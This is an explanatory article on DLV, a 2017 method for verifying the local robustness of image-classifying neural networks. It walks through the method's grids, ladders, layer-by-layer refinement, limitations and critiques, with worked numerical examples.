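# DLV: Verifying Image Classifiers by Exhaustive Search, Layer by Layer

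## What DLV set out to verify

DLV (Deep Learning Verification) is a method, and a software tool of the same name, for checking neural networks that classify images. It takes a trained network and a single image, and searches slightly altered versions of the image for one that the network labels differently. DLV returns such a version if it finds one, and if the search finishes without finding one, it reports that the network is safe for that image. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2017) presents the theory behind the tool and reports tests on several networks. Unlike earlier searches for such images, DLV's search is guaranteed to find a mislabelled variant if one exists within a given neighbourhood of the image and a given family of alterations.

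### Image classifiers as chains of layers

The classifiers DLV checks are *feed-forward* networks, chains of functions in which numbers pass only from input to output. The image enters as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey picture and three per pixel for a colour picture, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each layer computes a new list from the previous layer's list. The last layer produces one number for each possible label, and the network's answer is the label with the largest number. A layer's *activation* is the list of values its units take for a given input; at the input layer, it is the image itself.

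Each unit (or neuron) in a layer multiplies the values it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products and adds a constant. The sum then passes through a simple non-linear function, most commonly the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example with two inputs, three units in the first hidden layer and all constants set to zero. For the input (0, 1), the first layer's weighted sums are 1, −2 and 1, so its activation after the ReLU is (1, 0, 1). The next layer's weighted sums are 3, −2 and 8, which the ReLU turns into (3, 0, 8).

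Image classifiers also use *convolutional* layers. A unit in such a layer receives values from only a small patch of the picture, and many units share the same weights, each applying them to a different patch. This is equivalent to sliding one small pattern detector across the whole image. Each unit still computes a weighted sum, so the same formula covers both kinds of layer.

A training procedure automatically adjusts the weights until the network labels a large collection of example images correctly. The developers then measure its accuracy on images not used in training.

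### Adversarial examples and local robustness

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2014 that tiny changes to a correctly classified image can make a highly accurate network mislabel it. Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues wrote in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) that this discovery revived interest in network verification, which dated back to avionics work in the early 2000s.

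An *adversarial example* is an input that is close to a correctly classified one but gets a different label from the network, though a person would label both the same. The survey by Huang and colleagues reproduces a case in which changing a single pixel in a picture of a green traffic light makes a network label it red. The name is a little misleading, since the change doesn't have to be deliberate and could come from a scratch on the lens.

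"Close" needs a measure, and three are in common use. Take the difference between two images pixel by pixel. The L1 distance adds up the sizes of the differences. The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean one, the square root of the sum of their squares. The maximum distance, which mathematicians write L∞, is the largest single difference. The three can disagree sharply about which of two changes is the bigger. Suppose that one altered image differs from the original by 0.5 in a single pixel, and another by 0.05 in each of a hundred pixels:

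| Change to the image | L1 | L2 | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pixel by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A hundred pixels by 0.05 each | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

By the Euclidean measure the changes are equal. By L1 the second is ten times as large as the first, and by the maximum distance it is a tenth as large. These distances stand in for whether a person would still call the image the same thing, which nobody knows how to write as a formula. DLV assumes that a person would give every image in the neighbourhood it searches the same label as the original.

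With a distance in hand, the property that DLV is after is easy to state. A network is *locally robust* at an image if every input within a set distance of that image gets the same label. Huang, Kwiatkowska, Wang and Wu call this general safety. The order of the words matters here: one label has to serve for all the inputs. (The formula printed in the 2018 survey has it the other way round, so that each input need only have some label, which is true of any network; the explanation beside it makes the intended meaning plain.)

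Accuracy is an average over test images, whereas local robustness depends on the worst input in a neighbourhood, including inputs that nobody has photographed. A network could therefore label 99 out of 100 test images correctly without being locally robust at any of them.

The property is also narrow, because it covers only one image and its surroundings. *Thoughts on “Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks”* (2016), a blog post written weeks after the first preprint, welcomed the work but regretted that it could not establish that a classifier resists all perturbations below some size. Part of this limit is inherent in the problem. Any classifier that uses more than one label has boundaries between them, and inputs right beside a boundary always have near neighbours with another label. No useful network can therefore be robust at every input, so a general guarantee has to say which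 inputs it leaves out.

### What a solver can prove

Testing can find adversarial examples but cannot prove that there are none unless it covers every input. Several research groups turned to SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers for proofs. An SMT solver is a program that takes a logical formula containing arithmetic and decides whether any values of its variables make it true.

Leofante and colleagues explain the procedure with the formula "x ≥ y, and either y > 0 or x > 0, and y ≤ 0". The solver first ignores the arithmetic and replaces the comparisons x ≥ y, y > 0 and x > 0 with the statements A, B and C, which gives "A, and either B or C, and not B". Making A and C true and B false satisfies this. A second component then checks whether any numbers satisfy the corresponding comparisons, and finds that x = 1 and y = 0 do. If the comparisons had conflicted, the solver would have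 added the conflict as a further constraint and tried another combination. It stops when it finds suitable numbers or when no combination remains.

A ReLU network fits this format well. A unit with weighted sum u and output v becomes the clause "either u ≥ 0 and v = u, or u < 0 and v = 0". One formula can combine the clauses for all the units with two more conditions, that the input lies within the set distance of the given image and that its final label differs from that image's label. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, they give an input near the original with a different label. If it proves that no such values exist, the network is locally robust at that image. The difficulty is that each unit has two cases, so n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, and image classifiers have many thousands of units. DLV uses the solver Z3 on one layer at a time instead of giving it the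 entire network as one formula.

A verifier is *sound* if its "safe" verdicts are always true. It is *complete* if it always returns a proof or a real counterexample, never "unknown".

Methods that propagate bounds are sound but not complete. They compute, layer by layer, a range that contains each unit's value, but the ranges are often wider than necessary. Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1, two units that each compute max(0, x), and an output equal to the first unit minus the second. The output is always 0. But a method that keeps only each unit's range, 0 to 1, computes an output range of −1 to 1, so it cannot prove that the output stays below 0.5. In such cases, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) explains, the method returns "unknown" even though the property may hold. Verifiers built on exact SMT solving do reach a verdict given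 enough time, but a large network may take impractically long.

A verifier can be complete without being sound if it follows a complete procedure but a bug makes some of its proofs invalid. It then gives a verdict on every question, and every counterexample it reports is real, but some of its "safe" verdicts are wrong. These errors are hard to notice because, when no tool can find a counterexample, there is usually no independent record of the right answer. The organisers of the yearly competition for these tools therefore include a set of problems called SoundnessBench. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes an edition in which every problem had a counterexample. Some of the counterexamples were deliberately hard for standard attacks to find, so a "safe" verdict probably meant a bug in the verifier. *The 7th International Verification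 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists the benchmark again, with a second type of network added.

Papers differ in what they mean by "complete". *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, calls a verifier complete if it can certify every claim that holds. A program that answers "safe" to everything would meet this definition.

### From three hidden neurons to DLV

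In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Pulina and Tacchella described what they believed was the first formal verification of a machine-learning technique of this kind. Their network had only three hidden neurons. It took the six joint angles of an industrial robot arm and predicted the position of the arm's tip along one axis. In all 141 training examples the tip was within 0.35 metres of the centre, and they checked whether the network's output could ever leave that range.

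The network's hidden neurons used a smooth S-shaped function instead of the ReLU, and solvers cannot reason exactly about such functions. Pulina and Tacchella therefore covered the curve with boxes and used the solver HySAT to check the boxes instead. The approximation is sound because the boxes contain the curve, so a "safe" answer for the boxes also holds for the network. An "unsafe" answer may only mean that the boxes are too coarse, so the program ran the counterexample through the real network. If it proved spurious, the program shrank the boxes and tried again.

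The results confirm the gap between average and worst-case behaviour. The network's typical error on examples held out of training was 0.024 metres, which the two researchers thought very satisfactory for an application. But the program found joint angles that pushed the output beyond 0.55 metres. The tightest range it could prove was 0.575 metres either side of the centre, about 64% wider than the one they wanted.

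The method also showed early on that greater precision can take far more time. On a network with three hidden neurons, HySAT answered one easy question in 0.13 seconds with the coarsest boxes, 30 seconds with boxes a tenth as wide, and about 27 hours with boxes a hundredth as wide. The property being verified, that an output stays within a range, was also modest. *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016) pointed out that an engineer can guarantee it by clamping the output, whereas no similar fix will make a classifier give the right label.

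Huang, Kwiatkowska, Wang and Wu's first preprint, posted in October 2016, dealt with classification and with networks far larger than the robot-arm one. *Thoughts on “Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks”* credited the gain in scale to treating the network layer by layer. The same post noted that this approach also has DLV search around the activations of hidden layers, and that it is hard to say what it would mean for a person to look at a list of hidden values and judge that it still shows the same thing.

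The abstract of the preprint's second version described DLV as "the first SMT-based" verification framework for such networks. The third version, which became the accepted manuscript, calls it "novel" instead. That is easier to defend, because Pulina and Tacchella had already run a solver on a network's arithmetic in 2010 and published a follow-up on SMT solvers and neural networks in 2011. Reluplex, another SMT-based verifier, was also about to appear at the same conference as DLV.

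That conference was Computer Aided Verification (CAV), held in Heidelberg from 24 to 28 July 2017, where the paper accompanied an invited lecture by Kwiatkowska. According to the announcement on CAV's *Keynotes* page, the techniques can guarantee that adversarial examples "are found if they exist". On a University of Oxford page, Kwiatkowska described the aim as proving automatically that no adversarial examples exist in a neighbourhood of an image. The paper's abstract is worded more carefully and limits the guarantee to "the given region and family of manipulations".

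Even the limited version is ambitious, because there are so many images to check. If a pixel can take any value between 0 and 1, the neighbourhood of an image contains infinitely many others. An 8-bit pixel has only 256 possible values, so the number of nearby images is finite, but it can still be too large to test every one. Researchers commonly try out classifiers on handwritten digits, stored as grey pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. If each of the 784 pixels can stay as it is or become one level lighter or darker, which no one would notice, there are about 10³⁷⁴ possible pictures. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would get through about 3 × 10¹⁶ in a year. Can a verifier check all the images near a given one without trying each of them?

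## How a neighbourhood becomes a finite set of points

DLV lays a grid over the neighbourhood so that it has only finitely many points to test, and checks the network's label at each one. The steps from one grid point to the next span boxes that together fill the neighbourhood. Huang and colleagues define the grid so that it works at any layer, from the image to the deepest hidden layer.

### Regions, manipulations and boxes

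Let a be the activation that an image x produces at layer k. The *region* around a, written ηₖ(a), is the set of activations that should all lead to the same label. At the input layer, it could be every image within a distance d of x. At a hidden layer, it contains lists of hidden values, and the paper makes the same assumption about human judgement for these as it does for images.

The paper defines general safety, its name for local robustness, at any layer. The network N is safe for x and the region, in symbols N, ηₖ ⊨ x, if

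label(b) = label(a) for every activation b in ηₖ(a),

where label(b) is the label that results when the remaining layers process b. The change happens at layer k, but the comparison always concerns the network's final answer.

DLV moves through the region in steps called *manipulations*. A manipulation δ turns one activation into another by changing some or all of its values. Huang and colleagues intend manipulations to represent scratches, bad camera angles and weather, and users may supply their own. The ones DLV generates automatically only add or subtract a fixed amount. A tilted camera changes nearly every pixel by a different amount, so no single manipulation of this kind can reproduce its effect.

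Every manipulation has a box. If it leads from b to c, the box contains all the activations whose values lie between those of b and c in every dimension:

box(b, c) = all e with min(b(p), c(p)) ≤ e(p) ≤ max(b(p), c(p)) for every dimension p.

In two dimensions, the box of a step from (0, 0) to (1, 2) is a rectangle one unit wide and two units high. A step from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes only one value, so its box is a line segment.

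A set of manipulations is *valid* at a point if the point lies strictly inside the shape formed by their combined boxes. Four diagonal steps in the plane meet this condition, because each box fills one of the four quarters around the point. Steps up, down, left and right do not, because their boxes form a cross with no area, so every point of the cross is on its edge.

The same reasoning applies in n dimensions, where there are 2ⁿ combinations of "up" and "down". Each combination has its own corner of space next to the point, and a box that starts at the point can fill only one corner. A valid set therefore needs at least 2ⁿ manipulations.

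### The steps that DLV takes

DLV chooses n dimensions of the layer and holds all the others at their original values. Each chosen dimension p has a *span* sₚ, the size of one step, and a number mₚ of steps allowed in each direction. The region is then a box centred on a:

a(p) − mₚsₚ ≤ b(p) ≤ a(p) + mₚsₚ for each chosen dimension p.

A manipulation gives every chosen dimension a direction d(p), which is −1, 0 or +1, and moves it accordingly:

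δ(b)(p) = b(p) + d(p) × sₚ.

A manipulation moves each dimension down by its span, moves it up by its span, or leaves it unchanged. In n dimensions this gives 3ⁿ combinations. One combination changes nothing, which leaves 3ⁿ − 1 manipulations from each point. These include 2ⁿ diagonal moves, whose endpoints already surround the point. The other moves do not enlarge the enclosed region, but they reach points that diagonal moves alone would miss. With spans of 1, diagonal moves from (0, 0) can never reach (1, 0), because each one changes both coordinates by 1.

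After any sequence of steps, each dimension is a whole number of spans away from its starting value. If m steps are allowed in each direction, that number runs from −m to m, so each dimension has 2m + 1 possible values and a grid over n dimensions has (2m + 1)ⁿ points.

| Dimensions varied | Moves from a point | Grid points, one step each way | Grid points, two steps each way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
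| 2 | 8 | 9 | 25 |
| 5 | 242 | 243 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 59,048 | 59,049 | 9,765,625 |
| 150 | 3.7 × 10⁷¹ | 3.7 × 10⁷¹ | 7.0 × 10¹⁰⁴ |

The last row is realistic. For handwritten digits, Huang and colleagues let DLV vary up to 150 dimensions of the first hidden layer, with one step each way. The same formula with 784 dimensions and m = 1 gives the 10³⁷⁴ pictures counted earlier. A grid makes the search finite but still too long to run in full, so DLV can finish only because it searches small groups of dimensions separately.

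*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020), a survey that comes with simplified versions of the tools it covers, cuts the number of points more drastically. Its version of DLV varies one hidden unit at a time, up or down. With n dimensions and m steps each way, this gives 2n chains and only 2mn + 1 points in total, or 301 for 150 dimensions and one step. But the chains again form a cross, which has no volume, so almost all of the region lies off it. Because a search that finds nothing therefore doesn't show that a network is safe, the program declares it safe only if a separate calculation of bounds on the output proves the property.

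### A region with nine points

One of the networks in the DLV paper sorts points in the plane into those above a curve and those below it. Its input has just two values, so it is possible to write out the entire grid. The given point is (3.59, 1.11), the span is 1 in both dimensions, and one step is allowed each way. The region is therefore the square from 2.59 to 4.59 in the first coordinate and from 0.11 to 2.11 in the second. Eight manipulations lead away from the centre:

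| Directions | End point | Box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1, −1 | (2.59, 0.11) | [2.59, 3.59] × [0.11, 1.11] |
| −1, 0 | (2.59, 1.11) | line segment |
| −1, +1 | (2.59, 2.11) | [2.59, 3.59] × [1.11, 2.11] |
| 0, −1 | (3.59, 0.11) | line segment |
| 0, +1 | (3.59, 2.11) | line segment |
| +1, −1 | (4.59, 0.11) | [3.59, 4.59] × [0.11, 1.11] |
| +1, 0 | (4.59, 1.11) | line segment |
| +1, +1 | (4.59, 2.11) | [3.59, 4.59] × [1.11, 2.11] |

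The four boxes that have an area are unit squares, and together they fill the region exactly.

With a finer grid, the boxes around the centre no longer cover the whole region. If the span is 0.5 with two steps each way, the region stays the same but contains 25 grid points. The centre's boxes now extend only from 3.09 to 4.09 in one dimension and from 0.61 to 1.61 in the other, covering a quarter of the region's area. Covering the rest also requires the boxes around the centre's eight neighbours, so the search has to move outwards from point to point.

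### Ladders

A *ladder* is a chain of activations a₀, a₁, …, aⱼ inside the region. It starts at the given activation, so a₀ = a, and each later member results from applying a valid manipulation to the one before. No activation appears twice, and the chain stops at a point from which a further step leads out of the region. On the grid of nine points, one ladder is

(3.59, 1.11) → (4.59, 1.11) → (4.59, 2.11).

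Another step to the right would end at (5.59, 2.11), outside the square. (The caption to the paper's own drawing of ladders places the last member itself outside the region. The wording in the main text makes more sense, since otherwise a label change beyond the region would count against the network.)

To detect label changes, the paper borrows an idea from mathematical analysis, where the variation of a function is the sum of all its rises and falls. Let diff(b, c) be 0 if b and c have the same label and 1 if they don't. The variation along a ladder is

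diff(a₀, a₁) + diff(a₁, a₂) + … + diff(aⱼ₋₁, aⱼ),

which is the number of times the label changes on the way. The *total variation* of the region is the largest value that this sum takes on any ladder.

Suppose a network labels the corner (4.59, 2.11) "above" and the other eight points "below". The ladder just given has a variation of 1. One that goes from the centre to that corner and then down to (4.59, 1.11) has a variation of 2, the highest possible here because no ladder can visit the corner twice. A ladder that goes straight from the centre to (2.59, 1.11) has a variation of 0 because it does not pass through the corner, so the definition takes the maximum over all ladders.

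Liu and colleagues read the total variation slightly differently, as the greatest number of links on any path that join a point with the right label to a point with a wrong one. If the labels along a ladder for a picture of a seven are 7, 1 and 4, the paper's formula gives 2 and theirs gives 1. The difference doesn't affect verification, which depends only on whether the total is zero, because both versions give zero in the same cases.

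Zero variation would mean little if the ladders reached only a few places, so Huang and colleagues add two conditions on the set of ladders. The first is that the set must be *complete*, meaning that from any point on any ladder, every valid manipulation is the next step of some ladder in the set. The ladders then form a tree that starts at the given activation and branches in every allowed way. Taken literally, this condition conflicts with the ban on repeats, because one of DLV's moves always leads straight back to the previous point. Omitting those moves is harmless because the search has already checked the label at that point.

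The set must also be *covering*, which means that the boxes around the points of the ladders together contain the whole region:

ηₖ(a) ⊆ the union of box(b, δ(b)) over all points b on the ladders, except the last of each, and all valid manipulations δ at b.

On DLV's grid, the exception for last points leaves no part of the region uncovered, because a ladder can only end at the edge of the region, and the boxes around the points further in already extend to that edge.

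DLV checks a property called *safety with respect to manipulations*, written N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x, where Δₖ is the set of manipulations. The property holds if the total variation is zero for a complete and covering set of ladders.

With DLV's own manipulations, every grid point lies on at least one ladder that starts at a. No ladder has a label change, therefore, exactly when all the grid points share a's label. A program can check each of the (2m + 1)ⁿ points once instead of following the far more numerous ladders.

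### Why a gradient attack does not cover the region

Most programs that look for adversarial examples take a much shorter route. The *fast gradient sign method*, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014, uses the cost function J from training, a number that grows as the network becomes less inclined to give the image its label. The gradient of J records, for every pixel, how quickly the cost would rise if that pixel became lighter. The attack moves each pixel by a fixed amount ε in whichever direction raises the cost:

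δ(x) = x + ε × sign(gradient of J at x).

A gradient step is itself a manipulation, usually a diagonal one with span ε. Unlike in DLV, the gradient determines the direction, so only one move is available from each point. Repeating it produces a single chain, which Huang and colleagues describe as a ladder tree without branches. Such a tree isn't covering. In the square around (3.59, 1.11), one step of size 1 leads to one corner, and its box fills a quarter of the region. In n dimensions the share is 1/2ⁿ, which is about 10⁻²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit. Smaller steps don't help, because ten diagonal steps of 0.1 pass through 10 of the 400 small squares in the same region.

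Attacks often succeed within a few steps because the gradient leads them towards weak spots, so the volume they search is a poor measure of their usefulness. But a failed attack is weak evidence about the points it didn't test.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built networks in which such failures are certain to mislead, and these networks are the source of the competition problems with hidden counterexamples. They picked a random point near each of a set of inputs and trained the network to mislabel it, while also training the network to withstand gradient attacks around the same inputs. They capped the margin by which the wrong label won, because a wide margin made the planted point easier for attacks to find. They then ran a stronger attack and discarded every case in which it succeeded, which left 206 planted counterexamples in 26 networks. The result shows that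 counterexamples can exist close to an input even when strong attacks around it find nothing. It doesn't show how common they are in ordinary classifiers, since these networks were built to contain them.

DLV's ladders branch in every direction, so their boxes cover the whole region. But DLV checks labels only at the grid points, which are the corners of the boxes. The number of images it skips depends on the span. At the input layer, a span of one brightness level skips none, because neighbouring grid points are neighbouring 8-bit images. With a span of ten levels, a five-dimensional box contains 11⁵ = 161,051 different images, and DLV checks only the 32 at its corners.

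## How the search moves through the layers

If all the grid points in one layer have the right label, DLV lays a new grid over the next layer's activations, with steps at least as fine as the earlier ones. Smaller steps on the image itself would also leave fewer images untested, but the number of grid points would soon become unmanageable.

### Why look beyond the image

Huang and colleagues base this choice on a common view of what hidden layers do. Shifting a photograph of a cat by three pixels changes almost every pixel value, but the photograph still shows a cat. On this view, each layer of a trained network removes some of the variation that doesn't matter, so deep activations depend less on position or lighting and more on what the picture shows. By the end of the network, flat boundaries are enough to separate the classes.

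At the last hidden layer the boundaries are flat, because only weighted sums remain between that layer and the answer. The activations there that get a particular label form a convex set, so a straight line between any two of them stays in the set. If all the corners of a box have the same label, the whole box has it, so checking only the corners is enough. In earlier layers a boundary can bend, so it can cut into a box while leaving all its corners on the same side. Liu and colleagues note a practical benefit of searching close to the output, where counterexamples are easier to sample.

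A manipulation is *minimal* if no point between its two ends has a label different from both ends. If every step were minimal, checking the ends would be enough in any layer. Huang and colleagues consider minimality intractable to establish in a large network, so as a partial substitute they make the steps finer from layer to layer.

### Linking the regions

Let aₖ be the activation of the image x at layer k, and let φₖ be the function that computes layer k from layer k − 1. DLV also uses a map ψₖ in the opposite direction, which the paper takes to be the inverse of φₖ. Definition 6 in the paper sets three conditions on the regions:

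1. ηₖ(aₖ) contains only activations of layer k.
2. ηₖ(aₖ) contains aₖ itself.
3. ηₖ₋₁(aₖ₋₁) ⊆ ψₖ(ηₖ(aₖ)) for every layer after the input.

The last condition means that every activation in the earlier region, ηₖ₋₁, leads to one in the later region, ηₖ. So if ηₖ is generally safe, meaning that the remaining layers give every activation in it the right label, then ηₖ₋₁ is generally safe too.

Safety at the input, however, does not guarantee safety at a hidden layer, because the hidden region can contain activations that no input produces. The earlier network, which subtracts one max(0, x) unit from another, always outputs 0 for x between 0 and 1. If it answers "high" above 0.5 and "low" otherwise, every input gets "low". But the smallest box that contains all the hidden activations is the square with corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Although no input produces the activation (1, 0),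 it would give an output of 1 and the answer "high", so the network is unsafe at the hidden layer.

### Linking the steps

Definition 7 links the manipulations in adjacent layers. A step in layer k − 1 from b to δ(b) is *refinable* in layer k if some sequence of valid manipulations in layer k leads from φₖ(b) to φₖ(δ(b)). If every valid step from every activation in ηₖ₋₁ is refinable, the set Δₖ is a *refinement by layer* of the manipulations in layer k − 1.

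For example, suppose that a unit doubles its only input. A step from 3 to 4 in the earlier layer becomes a move from 6 to 8 in the later one, and the later layer's span determines whether the step is refinable:

| Span in the later layer | Values on the way | Refinable? | New points, as values in the earlier layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 6, 9 | No | – |
| 2 | 6, 8 | Yes | None |
| 0.5 | 6, 6.5, 7, 7.5, 8 | Yes | 3.25, 3.5, 3.75 |

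A span of 2 satisfies the definition of refinement by layer, but the search then tests nothing new. Liu and colleagues force the grid to become finer in their simplified version. To set each unit's span, they multiply the size of every incoming weight by the span of the unit it comes from, take the largest product, and multiply it by a factor below 1. With a factor of 0.5, the doubling unit gets a span of 1, so the search also tests the value 7, which corresponds to 3.5 in the earlier layer.

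Theorem 3 states what refinement achieves. If Δₖ is a refinement by layer, then

N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x implies N, ηₖ₋₁, Δₖ₋₁ ⊨ x.

To see why, suppose that the label changes at some step of a ladder in layer k − 1. The two ends of the step lead to two activations in layer k, which have the same two labels, and a sequence of steps in layer k joins them. The label has to change somewhere along that sequence, so a full search of layer k would find a change too. If it finds none, the earlier layer had none either. (The argument requires the joining steps to stay inside ηₖ. Definition 7 omits this requirement, but the formula that DLV gives to its solver includes it.)

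The theorem applies only to points that the ladders reach. If a search at a deep layer finds no change of label, then there is none on the image's grid either, but some images between those grid points could still have a different label.

### The procedure and the solver

The paper's Algorithm 1 combines these definitions. The user chooses a starting layer, and DLV then repeats three steps, with k as the current layer:

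1. Find a region ηₖ. After the starting layer, it must satisfy Definition 6 together with the previous region.
2. Find a set of manipulations Δₖ. After the starting layer, it must be a refinement by layer of the previous set.
3. Check whether N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x. If so, report that the network is safe at x with respect to this region and these manipulations, and continue with layer k + 1. If not, report an adversarial example.

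The procedure ends when it finds an adversarial example, reaches a layer set in advance or runs out of time.

At the starting layer, the user's settings fix the number of dimensions to vary, the span and the number of steps. In each later layer, DLV uses the solver Z3. It first picks the units to vary, so that every unit it varied in the previous layer feeds into at least one of them. Then it enlarges the new region until Z3 confirms that the region meets the third condition of Definition 6. This always succeeds because a large enough region exists.

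Choosing the steps is harder because Z3 has to satisfy a formula for every activation, rather than find one suitable set of numbers. It must find spans, and a maximum number of steps h, such that for every step from every activation in the earlier region, some sequence of at most h steps in the new layer reproduces that step. In practice, DLV accepts sequences that come within a set precision of their target. Huang and colleagues wrote in their 2018 survey that DLV uses Z3 this way to ensure that robustness at a deeper layer implies robustness at a shallower one.

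To label a hidden activation, DLV uses the Z3 solver to find an image that produces it, then runs the trained network on that image and takes the predicted class as the label. Each Z3 query covers only one layer or the step between two neighbouring layers. The network that Huang and colleagues tested on handwritten digits has 630,016 ReLU units, and they were unsure whether a method that encodes every unit at once could scale to networks of that size.

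### From a hidden activation back to an image

Finding the image requires running the layers in reverse, but most layers have no unique inverse. A ReLU outputs 0 for any weighted sum that is not positive, so the original sum can't be recovered from a 0. A *max-pooling* layer passes on only the largest value in each small patch, so the other values could have been anything up to that maximum.

Many images can therefore produce the same hidden activation. They all get the same label, because the remaining layers receive the same values, so DLV needs to find only one of them. It works backwards, using Z3 to find an activation of layer k − 1 that produces the one at layer k, then an activation of layer k − 2 that produces that one, and so on down to the image. Smooth S-shaped functions do have an exact inverse, which DLV applies directly.

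Working backwards in this way keeps each query small, but Z3 may pick an activation of layer k − 1 that no image produces, even though another choice would have led to an image. Unless the program goes back and tries other choices, it will then wrongly report that no image exists. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem in their version. They first run the remaining layers forward from the hidden activation to get its label. If the label is wrong, they solve a single optimisation problem, covering all the layers up to k, to find the nearest suitable image within the input region. This determines whether such an image exists, but the optimisation problem grows with every layer.

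Some hidden activations, like (1, 0) in the small network, do not come from any image. DLV cannot label them by running the network, so it discards them.

When images do produce a wrongly labelled activation at a hidden layer, the wrong label shows an error at the input only if at least one of those images lies in the input region η₀, close to the original. The images all share a label, but one may be almost identical to the original while another looks nothing like it. If Pre₀(b) is the set of all inputs that produce the activation b, the condition is that Pre₀(b) ∩ η₀ is not empty.

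A user who starts at a hidden layer may not have specified an input region. In that case, Huang and colleagues propose checking only whether some input that produces b has a different label from the original image. This weaker check doesn't limit the distance between the two images.

### The two-dimensional network

The network that sorts points in the plane illustrates the procedure. It has two inputs, three hidden layers of 20 ReLU units each, and two outputs. Huang and colleagues trained it on 5,000 points to more than 99% accuracy. DLV started at the input layer with the point (3.59, 1.11), the square extending 1 from it in each direction, and the grid of nine points.

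All nine points had the same label. The square also contained points with the other label, but they lay between the grid points, so the search missed them. In the paper's notation, N, η₀, Δ₀ ⊨ x was true although N, η₀ ⊨ x was false. The procedure continued with the first hidden layer.

In the first hidden layer, DLV selected units 17 and 19, and let unit 17 vary by 3.6 and unit 19 by 3.52 in either direction. Huang and colleagues report that the new region and steps satisfied Definitions 6 and 7. When DLV mapped the new grid back to the plane, one of the grid's points had the other label. The network was therefore safe with respect to manipulations at the input layer but not at the first hidden layer. This is consistent with Theorem 3, because safety passes only from the later layer to the earlier one.

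Definition 6 holds here only if the hidden region is read loosely, presumably as constraining only units 17 and 19 while the point in the plane determines the other 18. Moving a point normally changes most of the 20 units, so a region that kept those 18 at their original values could hardly contain the activations of every point in the square. Two positive unit values are usually enough to determine a point in the plane, but if all 20 values were chosen independently, there would almost never be a point that produces them all.

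If the hidden grid had also missed the change, DLV would have followed Algorithm 1 by declaring the network safe at the first hidden layer and going on to the second and third. If it had found nothing there either, it would have returned a "safe" verdict for a square that contains both labels. That verdict would have been correct only for the points DLV tested, and the user could not have known this from the output. For this reason, Liu and colleagues describe the original DLV as sound only when its search tree is minimal.

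In principle, searching the last hidden layer could have prevented this. The label sets in that layer are convex, so if the regions satisfied Definition 6 exactly and the grid covered the full range of every unit, a wrong label anywhere in the square would mean a wrong label at some corner of the grid. DLV lacks this guarantee because it varies only selected units, while the label depends on all of them.

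Discarding activations that have no input can also hide a real change. Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden units, u = max(0, x) and v = max(0, x − 0.5). Let the label be B if u − 2v exceeds 0.4, and A otherwise. Inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 then get B. The box around the hidden activations has four corners:

| Corner (u, v) | u − 2v | Label | Input that produces it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
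| (0, 0) | 0 | A | x = 0 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0 | A | x = 1 |
| (0, 0.5) | −1 | A | None |
| (1, 0) | 1 | B | None |

No input maps to the only corner that gets the label B. A program that discards such corners therefore finds only the label A, even though a fifth of the inputs get B. Keeping these corners would avoid the mistake, but it would also raise false alarms like the one at (1, 0) in the network whose output is always 0.

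### Lindsey Kuper's objection

Even a perfect search would depend on choosing the right region. The DLV paper's Assumption 1 appeals to human judgement at every layer, and in the blog post *Thoughts on “Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks”*, Lindsey Kuper questioned what that could mean for lists of hidden values. Kuper later worked on verification with four of Reluplex's five authors, which led to the paper *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018). A post on the same blog, *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks at SysML 2018* (2018), announced a poster on that work.

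If a person would give everything in the region one label, as assumed, a network that gives two must be wrong somewhere. Without that assumption, the change of label may be correct. Kuper also suspected that DLV's manipulations could produce supposedly adversarial images with alterations obvious to a person, and thought one of the paper's own pictures was an example.

Huang and colleagues searched hidden layers because they took deep activations to represent what a picture shows, so that pictures with nearby activations should show the same thing. Relying on that view here would assume what DLV is meant to test, because adversarial examples are the cases in which the network's representation differs from human judgement.

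The paper's check against the input region is a better answer. If DLV reports a hidden activation only when some image in η₀ produces it, the hidden region only determines where DLV searches. A person then has to judge only images near the original, and Definition 6 ensures that the hidden region covers the activations of all these images. Assumption 1 is needed only at the input layer.

This reply works for the two-dimensional network, where the search began with a square in the input plane. In the image experiments, however, the search began at the first or second hidden layer, and the settings defined the region's size by how much the hidden values could change. A person can still check whether any picture DLV returns shows the same thing as the original. A "safe" verdict comes with no picture, and if it covers changes of up to 1 in each of 150 hidden values, it is hard to know which images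 that includes.

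## The shortcuts that make the search feasible

If DLV's grid has 150 dimensions and allows one step in either direction along each, testing all 3¹⁵⁰ points at a billion per second would take about 10⁵⁵ years. DLV tests a few thousand points instead. In the 2018 lecture *Safety verification for deep neural networks*, Kwiatkowska called exhaustive analysis of such regions impractical and listed some of DLV's shortcuts as "heuristics for scalability".

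### Choosing which dimensions to change

The 150 dimensions that DLV varies are already a small selection, less than 1% of the 21,632 units in the first hidden layer of the network for handwritten digits. A grid over all the units would have about 10¹⁰³²¹ points.

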